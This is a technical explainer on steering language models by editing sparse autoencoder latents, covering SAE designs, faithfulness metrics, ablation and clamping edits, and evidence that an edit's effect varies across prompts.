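# Steering Language Models with Sparse Autoencoder Latents: Measuring Whether an Effect Holds Across Contexts

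## Sparse autoencoder latents and the ways to edit them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in that dictionary is a latent. Many latents respond to something a person can recognise, such as a landmark or a bug in code. Researchers use latents to read what a model is processing and to change what it does.

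To steer a model, a researcher strengthens or removes one latent while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In the best-known case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, raised a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its observed maximum, and Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. This result shows that an edit can work, but not how often the same edit would work on untested prompts. Measuring that requires care in specifying exactly what the edit was.

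Many papers call latents "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for the learned directions, to distinguish them from the conceptual features that supposedly make up the model's representations. The distinction matters for steering because a latent is a product of the autoencoder's training, and the model may not compute with the same units.

### The residual stream and the logits

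A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that share one design. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each block takes that vector as input and adds to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. Steering work usually applies an SAE at one point on this path, often about halfway through the blocks.

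After the last block, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, so raising one token's logit relative to the others makes that token more likely. An edit halfway up the stack affects the logits partly through the direct path and partly by changing what the remaining blocks compute.

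Information moves only forwards through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with a pair of sentences that both begin with "The bar", one about a pub's closing time and the other about a piece of metal. The model has the same vector at "bar" in both, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Likewise, an edit at one token can affect only that position and later ones.

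### Encoder, decoder and three kinds of SAE

Write x for the activation at one token, a vector of n numbers. The SAE has M latents, with M much larger than n. Its encoder turns x into a code z, a list of M numbers of which nearly all are zero:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and σ a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

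x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The number zᵢ is the activation of latent i, and the vector dᵢ is its decoder direction, usually of length one. The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder as the generative half, so they represent the latent by dᵢ, which steering also uses, rather than by the encoder's weights.

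Training pushes the SAE to keep the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while using few latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for a given training method and dictionary size, more sparsity typically reduces reconstruction accuracy. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The three common SAE designs differ mainly in the function σ applied to the encoder's raw output πᵢ for each latent.

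- **ReLU:** zᵢ = max(0, πᵢ). The training loss adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, the L1 penalty, to encourage zeros.
- **TopK:** zᵢ = πᵢ for the k largest entries, and zero for all others.
- **JumpReLU:** zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ exceeds a learned threshold θᵢ, and zero otherwise. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly.

Templeton and colleagues used the ReLU design to train dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, the L1 penalty is known to shrink every positive activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using TopK, where the researcher sets L0 by choosing k. They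 used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

A threshold can remove a latent's false positives without weakening its correct activations. Suppose a latent's raw output is 5 when its concept is present and often 0.5 when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets the 0.5 through. Lowering the offset by 1 removes this false positive but also reduces the 5 to 4, whereas a threshold of 1 removes it and leaves the 5 unchanged. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as good as TopK ones at the same sparsity, and often slightly better.

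Under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on how its raw output ranks against those of other latents, so the same raw output can be kept on one prompt and set to zero on another. Steering edits that depend on the latent's current activation therefore also depend on the other latents.

### Where labels come from

A newly trained latent is only a number and a direction, so researchers find out what it stands for by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each latent. For the bridge latent, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on other bridges and monuments.

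With thousands or millions of latents, nobody can read all the examples, so a language model writes most labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a test of these labels. A language model first describes a latent from a range of passages that activate it. The model is then given new passages, some that activate the latent at various strengths and some random controls, and uses its description to predict which ones activate the latent. The latent's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions.

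Such a score can be high even when the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well under an earlier automated method. The larger problem for steering is that the procedure examines only the inputs a latent responds to. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond consistently to something and have no function, so they paired their examples with steering experiments.

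A label based on activating texts would have been a poor guide to steering with two latents that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They also described latents by the tokens each decoder direction would directly favour, which they found by multiplying the normalised direction by the unembedding matrix. One latent, in an early layer of Gemma 2, responded strongly to the word "primary", and its direction also favoured "primary". Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". The other latent, in a later layer, had a direction that favoured "hair", but none of the tokens that activated it most were among those its direction favoured (an input score of zero). Steering with it at a suitable strength produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

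### Two senses of a faithful reconstruction

Papers call an SAE faithful in two different senses. One concerns the activations themselves. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E stands for the average over many tokens. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. "Variance explained" is one minus this error.

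The other sense concerns the model's output. Researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text. They usually use cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the actual next token. McDougall and colleagues call the increase in this loss "delta LM loss". Others measure how much the model's whole output distribution changes. A reconstruction can do well in one sense and badly in the other, since a small error in a direction that later blocks depend on may do more damage than a large error elsewhere.

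FVU can also make a dictionary look better than it is because some models have "massive activations", extremely large values concentrated in a few dimensions and positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model in which a single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. All the other directions together carry only about a thousandth of the variance, so missing a third of it adds about 0.04% to the overall error. Someone who wants to steer with a latent for a topic or a language probably cares about the variance in these other directions, which barely affects the overall figure.

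The loss-based sense has its own trap. Many papers report "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) scores SAEs using three losses. H is the model's normal loss, H\* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. An SAE that outputs only zeros gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. But zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that H₀ is very large, and even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions substituted into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

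Neither sense of faithfulness concerns individual latents. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a single latent for each one. Those latents would be of no use for understanding the model. Finding out whether a more faithful dictionary is better for steering therefore requires experiments.

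### Five edits and the error term

Since x = x̂ + e, raising latent i's activation by some amount δ while leaving the error term alone changes the activation to

x′ = x + δdᵢ

All five common edits have this form when they keep the error. They differ in how they set δ.

| Edit | Amount δ along dᵢ | If the latent is inactive (zᵢ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering with coefficient α | α | pushes by α |
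| Clamping to a value c | c − zᵢ | pushes by c |
| Scaling by a factor s | (s − 1)zᵢ | changes nothing |
| Zero-ablation | −zᵢ | changes nothing |
| Mean-ablation to a reference value r | r − zᵢ | pushes by r |

Additive steering is the simplest method and does not need the encoder. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the decoder direction once, with α = 1, at the final token of each context. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also steered at the last position of the prompt. An edit at that position affects the next prediction but does not change how the model processes the earlier tokens.

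To clamp a latent, the researcher encodes x, stores the error e, overwrites zᵢ with c, decodes, and adds e back. Templeton and colleagues did this for every input and at every token position, so the edit changed how the model processed the prompt as well as what it wrote. Jørgensen and Hansen did the same, including at the beginning-of-sequence token. The value c can be negative, even though the encoder never outputs a negative number. To suppress knowledge of biology in one SAEBench test, Karvonen and colleagues clamp selected latents to negative values, but only at tokens where those latents are active. This condition leaves unrelated text unedited wherever the latents are inactive.

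The value of c can also come from another prompt. In a different test, SAEBench encodes the tokens "Tokyo" and "Paris", copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan. This edit applies only at the city's token.

Steering coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly. Templeton and colleagues expressed c in multiples of the latent's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and typically tried values from −10 to 10. Jørgensen and Hansen tried raw values from 100 to 575. A coefficient of 5 means something different on each of these scales, and also when it multiplies a direction of length one.

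Scaling strengthens or weakens a latent's existing activation. It cannot introduce a concept on a prompt where the latent is inactive, so it is a gentler edit but often ineffective for steering towards something new. Zero-ablation is scaling with s = 0, and it shows what the latent was contributing. Guo and colleagues ablated at every position except the first, so their edit depended on where in the prompt the latent was active. In two of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues zeroed groups of 5 to 500 latents and measured the result with small classifiers applied to the SAE's output, without running the rest of the language model. They regard zeroing as a stricter test than steering of whether a group captures a concept, because the concept disappears only if the group includes every latent that carries it. With steering, a few latents can be enough to change behaviour even when many others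 also carry the concept.

Mean-ablation replaces a latent's activation with a fixed reference value, usually an average. Guo and colleagues write this edit as a change of r − zᵢ at each position, where r is the reference value and zᵢ is the latent's activation. The word "ablation" can mislead, because the edit strengthens the latent when its activation is below r.

The literature also contains an edit that sounds like zero-ablation and is not. In directional ablation, which Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) used in *LangFIR* to test latents for particular languages, the researcher removes everything in the activation that lies along dᵢ:

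x′ = x − (dᵢ · x)dᵢ

with dᵢ of length one. This takes out the latent's own contribution together with anything that other latents, the decoder's offset or the error term put along the same line.

Some studies drop the error term and pass x̂ + δdᵢ, which equals x + δdᵢ − e, to the next block. This both adds δdᵢ and removes e, and e is removed even when δ is zero. Arad and colleagues steered this way, adding a multiple of the largest latent activation to the chosen latent and passing on the decoded result. When such a run is compared with the untouched model, some of the difference may come from the missing error rather than the latent.

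Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran the model once on the plain reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the chosen latent, then subtracted one set of logits from the other. Both runs omit the error term e, so the difference isolates the latent's effect. However, this measures the effect in a slightly altered model, whose later blocks may not respond quite as the original's would.

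### A worked example

Take a model whose activations have just two numbers, and an SAE with two decoder directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and no offset. A real SAE would have many more directions than dimensions, but two will fit on paper. The activation is x = (2, 1), and the encoder gives the latents activations of 1.2 and 1.0. The reconstruction is

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.8)

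and the error term is (2, 1) − (1.8, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.2). The table applies each edit to the first latent. For mean-ablation it assumes an average activation of 0.5.

| Edit to the first latent | δ | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.8) |
| Add 5 | 5 | (7, 1) | (6.8, 0.8) |
| Clamp to 5 | 3.8 | (5.8, 1) | (5.6, 0.8) |
| Scale by 2 | 1.2 | (3.2, 1) | (3, 0.8) |
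| Zero-ablate | −1.2 | (0.8, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Mean-ablate to 0.5 | −0.7 | (1.3, 1) | (1.1, 0.8) |

Adding 5 and clamping to 5 give different results because the latent is already at 1.2, so clamping adds only 3.8. Every edit that keeps the error leaves the second number at 1, because d₁ has no component there. Dropping the error lowers the second number to 0.8, even though no edit targets it. Zero-ablation leaves 0.8 in the first number, with 0.6 from the second latent and 0.2 from the error. Directional ablation would also remove this remaining 0.8 and give (0, 1).

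Suppose the first latent is 6 in another context, with everything else the same, so that the activation is (6.8, 1). Adding 5 gives (11.8, 1), the same change as before. Clamping to 5 gives (5.8, 1), which weakens the latent by 1. Clamping a latent to 5 across many prompts therefore strengthens it on most of them but weakens it on those where it was already above 5. The effects may then have opposite signs even if the model uses the latent the same way on every prompt. Duan chose additive steering to avoid these sign flips. Clamping well above the latent's natural range also avoids them, though the size of the change still varies from prompt to prompt.

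### Four questions inside "reliable"

A paper's claim that a latent reliably changes behaviour may rest on any of four measurements, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. Hoang and colleagues draw a related distinction between what a latent detects, whether it matters causally, and how its effects vary across contexts.

One way to test whether an edit's effect has the same direction in each context is to make the edit on many prompts, record the change in the logits each time, and compare the directions of those changes. An edit that raises a group of tokens on one prompt and lowers them on another has poor effect consistency, even if the average over prompts looks reasonable.

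An edit can have a consistent effect across contexts that is still too small to change any word of the output. A larger edit also does not necessarily have a larger effect. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When they zeroed the latent that an activation-based method had ranked first for the task, the probability barely moved. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it does not show how common the problem is.

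*Does the effect match the label?* At high strength, the latent for "primary" had the obvious effect of making a model repeat "school", which no one would have expected from the label. To answer this question, the researcher has to choose a target, such as a list of tokens or a correct answer, before looking at the steered text.

An edit can have unwanted effects. In the Paris test, it should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Duan measured side effects inside the model by counting the latents in a later layer that shifted by more than a set threshold after the edit. Others, such as lost fluency or wrong answers on unrelated tasks, appear only in the output, so what a researcher finds depends on where they look.

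## Why one edit can have different effects in different contexts

Additive steering adds the same vector to the activation on every prompt. Its effect on the output can still vary because the later blocks process the whole activation, and the rest of the activation depends on the prompt.

### The first-order effect on the logits

Let ℓ(x) be the list of logits that the model produces when its later blocks run on the activation x, with the rest of the prompt held constant. Steering with coefficient α and decoder direction d changes the logits by

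Δℓ = ℓ(x + αd) − ℓ(x) ≈ α J(x) d

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each number in the activation x. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one number in x changes. The product J(x)d therefore gives the rate at which each token's logit changes as x moves along the decoder direction d.

The researcher chooses α and d comes from the dictionary, so only J(x) depends on the prompt. Duan used this approximation to motivate a study of side effects and pointed out that a latent's effect is stable only if J(x)d keeps the same direction across contexts. If only the length of J(x)d changes, the same tokens gain and lose by different amounts, but a change in direction changes which tokens gain and lose.

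The residual stream gives the Jacobian a useful structure. Each block adds its output to its input, so the block's own Jacobian is I + B(x), where I is the identity matrix and B(x) is the derivative of what the block adds. For an edit after block k in a model with L blocks, the chain rule gives

J(x) = U N(x) (I + B_L(x)) … (I + B_{k+1}(x))

where U is the unembedding matrix and N(x) is the derivative of the final normalisation. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term, U N(x), that passes through no later block. This is the direct path, and apart from the normalisation it is the same for every prompt. All the other terms pass through at least one block and change with the prompt. An edit near the output has fewer of these terms, so more of its effect should follow the direct path. An edit at an earlier token has no direct path to the next prediction, and only attention can carry it there.

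### How the prompt changes the Jacobian

Transformers normalise the activation before each block uses it and again before the unembedding. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and that normalising divides it by its length. An edit along d = (1, 0) changes only the first number before normalisation, but it can change both afterwards. At x = (3, 4), a small edit along d lowers the second normalised number at a rate of 0.096. At x = (6, 8), which is twice as long, the rate is half as large. At x = (−3, 4), the second number rises at a rate of 0.096. If a token's logit depends on that number, the same edit can therefore raise the logit in one context and lower it in another.

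Attention carries information between positions. For each token, it scores every position up to that token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to combine information from those positions. If later tokens give the edited position almost no weight, almost none of the edit reaches them. An edit can also change the weights, but a weight near 0 or 1 changes little when its score changes slightly. The slope of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and about 0.01 when w is 0.99. The same edit may therefore redirect attention on an ambiguous prompt and have almost no effect on one where a single position already has nearly all the weight.

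The other main part of a block, the MLP, processes each position separately. In Gemma and Qwen models, each of its hidden units multiplies a gate φ(g) by a value u, and both g and u depend on the activation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the first-order response of such a layer. For one hidden unit it is

φ′(g) u δg + φ(g) δu

where δg and δu are the changes that the edit makes to g and u. The first term changes sign if u is positive on one prompt and negative on another. If the gate is closed, φ(g) and its slope φ′(g) are both close to zero and the unit passes on almost nothing.

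A latent's effects can also vary because of what the model uses it for. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B strings of random words in which a pattern appears twice, and the correct next word is the one that followed the pattern the first time. Strengthening a latent that supports this copying should favour a different word on each prompt, even if the model uses the latent in the same way each time. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, and contrast them with value-like latents, which are tied to stable information such as the country a city is in.

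There is some evidence that Jacobians vary less than this might suggest. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared the Jacobians of a single layer at different activations and found strong correlations between them. They then approximated each block by a linear function around the average activation for one set of prompts, and used these approximations to steer toxicity, truthfulness and refusal.

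This is encouraging for steering in general, but less so for a fixed edit. An edit halfway through the model passes through many layers, and modest differences between their Jacobians can compound. Skifstad and colleagues also scaled each edit by how far the activation was from a target value along the steering direction, rather than adding the same vector each time, which corrects part of the error from the linear approximation.

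*First-Order Steering* (2026) converts small trained changes to a model's weights into steering vectors. To first order, the vector that best imitates a weight change depends on the activation, so it can differ between contexts. The method uses the mean of these vectors over a sample of activations because that is the single vector with the smallest average squared error. If the vectors differ widely, their mean may not imitate the weight change well in any of the contexts.

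### What changes when the edit is large

The Jacobian describes only the slope at the starting activation. For a single output F, such as the log-probability of one token, the next term in the expansion is quadratic:

F(x + αd) − F(x) = α ∇F(x)·d + ½α² dᵀH(x)d + …

The gradient ∇F(x) contains the slopes of F, and the matrix H(x) contains its second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the activation changes. Doubling α doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

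The linear estimate's error varies widely in practice. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) replaced the activations of attention heads and neurons with activations from an altered prompt, and compared the measured effects with linear estimates. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Errors were largest for factual recall, at 42% to 69%.

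Most of the linear estimate's error came from the rest of the network, not the edited component. In three model families, the curvature along the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the edited component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting the edited component is therefore of little help in judging whether a linear estimate is safe. Adding the quadratic term reduced the error from 20% to 8% on one task with Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 61% to 57% on factual recall with Gemma 2 9B. Zhang and Wang mostly studied heads and neurons, so the exact figures may not apply to latents.

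An edit's effect can also depend on context because logits are converted to probabilities. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which logits are a linear function of the activation, so steering changes the logits by the same amounts in every context. They proved that, as the steering coefficient increases, the probability of most tokens nevertheless rises to a peak and then falls, and that the coefficient at the peak depends on the context.

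The same change to the logits can make a token more likely in one context and less likely in another, because the token's probability also depends on the starting logits. Suppose that steering with coefficient α adds 2α to the logit of token A, α to that of B and nothing to that of C, the only other token. The probability of B peaks at α = (c − a)/2, where a and c are the starting logits of A and C. The peak is at α = 2 on a prompt where C starts 4 ahead of A, and at α = 1 on a prompt where C starts 2 ahead. Raising α from 1 to 2 therefore makes B more likely on the first prompt and less likely on the second.

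For extremely large coefficients, the dependence on context disappears in an unhelpful way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if a researcher steers every position of a transformer, normalisation makes the logits converge to

LN(v) Uᵀ

where v is the steering vector and LN is the final normalisation. The prompt does not appear in this expression. Similar outputs on many prompts are therefore weak evidence of control if the coefficient is very high, since the model may simply have stopped using the prompt. Their experiments used vectors computed from contrasting sets of prompts, but the proof applies to any nonzero direction, including a latent's.

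### Why activation data cannot determine an edit's effect

Many methods choose latents without making any edits. They look for latents whose activations vary with the behaviour of interest, for instance by calculating correlations. Guo and colleagues asked whether such data can determine what an edit will do. The quantity they want to know is the intervention attribution, which is the first-order effect averaged over prompts:

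A(Δ) = E[Δ(x)·∇F(x)]

Here x stands for the activations at all positions except the first, so the formula also covers edits at several tokens. Δ(x) is the edit, which may differ between prompts, and F is the log-probability of the correct answer. One backward pass gives the gradient for each prompt.

Suppose a researcher records activations of the form (a, b) and observes an output of 1 at (1, 0) and 3 at (3, 0). The response functions F = a and G = a − 5b both fit these observations, so any correlation or regression calculated from the data is the same for both. If the researcher then steers by adding (0, 1), F does not change and G falls by 5. Replacing −5 with any other number gives a function that fits the data equally well, so the observations are compatible with any effect of this edit.

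The general proof uses the same idea. Let V be the set of directions that can be built from differences between observed activations. Take a vector ζ perpendicular to V and an observed activation x₀, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₀)

The added term is zero on every observed activation, but it changes the average effect of an edit by ζ·ū, where ū is the average edit. Unless ū lies entirely within V, the average effect can take any positive or negative value, depending on the choice of ζ.

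In Guo and colleagues' experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit, measured by length, lay outside V. This is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten directions. A large and varied corpus would cover many more directions, but it still would not determine how the model responds to an edit, because a finite number of points does not fix the slope of a curved function. This result limits only what can be learned from activation data alone, and anyone who has the model can compute its gradient.

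### Three reasons a probe gets the effect wrong

A correlation can rank latents, but it does not predict how much an edit will change the output. To obtain a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a regression of the output on d·x at the final token. They multiplied the slope of this regression by the average change that the edit makes to d·x. The result is the probe-implied change, P(Δ), and it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

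P(Δ) − A(Δ) = S + O − C

They give a small example of each term.

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | P | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, S | The slope across prompts differs from the model's average slope at each prompt | x is −1 or 1, F = x³, the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term, O | The probe's input varies together with something the edit leaves alone | Two numbers are always equal, F is the second, the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
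| Edit–gradient covariance, C | The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together | x is 0 or 2, F = x²/4, the edit sets x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the cubic example, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. This gap arises when the response curves between prompts.

The omitted-variable term is familiar from statistics. If two latents usually fire together and the model uses only one, a probe makes both appear to matter. The same thing happens when the model uses a latent at an earlier token and the probe is applied only to the last token.

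The covariance term is zero for additive steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt, but it matters for zero-ablation and clamping. In the table's example, the edit is largest where the model is most sensitive, and multiplying the average edit by the average slope misses this. The gradient attribution also overstates the effect by a factor of two in this example, because the curve flattens as x approaches 0. Setting x to 0 changes F by 0 on one prompt and by −1 on the other, an average of −½, which the probe happens to predict correctly. Whether gradients do better than probes on real models therefore has to be tested.

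### How well gradients predicted real edits

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, finding antonyms, completing patterns and doing arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and kept 1,755 others for evaluation. They fitted probes only within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length, to avoid measuring differences between answers.

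They then zero-ablated latents one at a time and compared the actual change in the answer's log-probability with several predictions of that change. The errors below are average absolute errors, in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Error, prompt's own gradient | Error, average gradient of similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
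| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.032 |

The sign figures cover only ablations that changed the output. The probe scored 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing, mostly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive at the final token, even if ablating it at earlier tokens changes the output. Probes that average over all positions largely avoid this problem, but their predicted sign still differed from the attribution's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average. They also overestimated the size of the effects.

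The last two columns are the most relevant to context. Both predictions use the actual edit on each prompt and differ only in the gradient. Replacing the prompt's own gradient with the average gradient of other prompts with the same task, answer and length doubled the error on GPT-2 and almost quadrupled it on Llama. On the Gemma models the error rose by only 11% to 19%, but predictions from the prompt's own gradient were already less accurate there. They had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real changes, compared with more than 0.9 on GPT-2 and Llama. So the model's sensitivity to an edit can vary appreciably even among prompts that look very similar.

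The gradient also predicted the "Turkish" result, in which removing the latent ranked 23rd had a far larger effect than removing the one ranked first. The predicted changes in standardised log-probability were 0.224 for the 23rd-ranked latent and 0.012 for the first-ranked one, and the actual changes were 0.201 and 0.015. The ranking came from FDFI, which scores how strongly each latent's activation is associated with the output while allowing for correlations between latents.

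Removing the latent ranked 23rd had much less effect on two other prompts about languages. It raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and that of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. The edit was larger on the Italy prompt, but its standardised effect was less than half as large (0.017 against 0.045). The gradient predicted both effects closely. Only a modest part of the difference between them would be explained by "Italian" already being the likelier answer, which left its probability less room to rise.

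### Where the gradient stops being useful

Gradients predicted the effects of very small steering steps almost perfectly. When Guo and colleagues chose the latents with the largest probe slopes and moved the activation by a quarter of a standard deviation along each decoder direction, the attribution had the correct sign in all 380 cases. However, the answer's probability typically changed by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is almost guaranteed to match the direction of changes that small.

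They repeated the test on latents that FDFI had selected, with steps as large as each latent's maximum activation. The attribution still had the correct sign in about 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, but it was wrong by more than half its own size in 4% to 24%. At five times the maximum activation, this share rose to between 65% and 74%. Researchers often steer at such strengths. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values up to ten times the maximum.

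Even these figures may overstate the accuracy of the linear approximation. The measured response was half the difference between the results of a positive and a negative step, divided by the step size, which cancels the quadratic term. Steering in one direction keeps that term, so its effect could depart from the linear prediction at a smaller step size.

Editing several latents at once can also fail even when the prediction for each latent is good. On the Italian prompt, Guo and colleagues removed ten latents selected by attribution. The summed gradients predicted that the standardised log-probability would rise by 0.316, but it fell by 0.066.

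The same limit applies to choosing latents. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked which score ranked the latent with the strongest steering response first. Random choice would pick that latent in about three of the 28.

| Step size | Attribution | FDFI score | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

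Attribution is clearly the best of these scores up to the latent's natural maximum, but at five times that level it does little better than chance.

Attribution did better in a separate test, in which Guo and colleagues zero-ablated groups of up to ten latents on prompts they had not used for selection. Groups chosen by attribution had larger effects than groups chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. Their effects were also larger than those of FDFI's groups in 23, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a general advantage. The test somewhat favours attribution, because attribution selects for a large effect on the answer's log-probability, which is also what the test measures. The test would also count a large effect in the wrong direction as a success. Arad and colleagues designed their output score for a different aim, which is to steer text towards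 a particular subject.

### From one token to a long answer

These predictions all concern the log-probability of a known answer, with the correct tokens supplied to the model. When a model writes freely, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. A small change in probability may leave the text as it was, or it may change an early word and lead to a very different answer. The Jacobian at the first token does not describe later activations, because they depend on text the model has not yet written.

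The effect of steering can even reverse partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding the direction of an unrelated latent at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and steered it with a latent for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering unchanged, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75.

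Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 control responses without steering. The off-topic text seems to trigger many of the restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when steering was on. After a restart, the new on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement. The four smaller models in the study restarted successfully in less than 1% of responses. The count includes only restarts that the model announced in words, so it would miss answers in which the model returned to the topic without saying so.

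## Experiments that repeat one edit across many contexts

A researcher can test whether an edit has the same effect across contexts by applying it to many prompts and comparing the changes in the logits. Researchers did this first with steering vectors, which do not need an SAE, and later with latents. Both were less reliable than their average effects suggest.

### Steering vectors that sometimes push the wrong way

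Researchers compute a steering vector from contrasting examples instead of taking a direction from a dictionary. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) started from multiple-choice questions where one answer shows a trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and the other does not. They recorded the model's activation at each answer's token and averaged the difference over the training questions.

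On new questions, they added this vector at the last token, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit of the answer that matches the trait minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against the multiplier is the question's "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset and was negative for some questions, including almost half of those in several datasets. Earlier work had mostly reported average effects, which can still be positive in such datasets.

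Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the trait's answer was A or B, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Many vectors still worked better when the trait's answer was a particular letter, or "Yes" rather than "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. These biases explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

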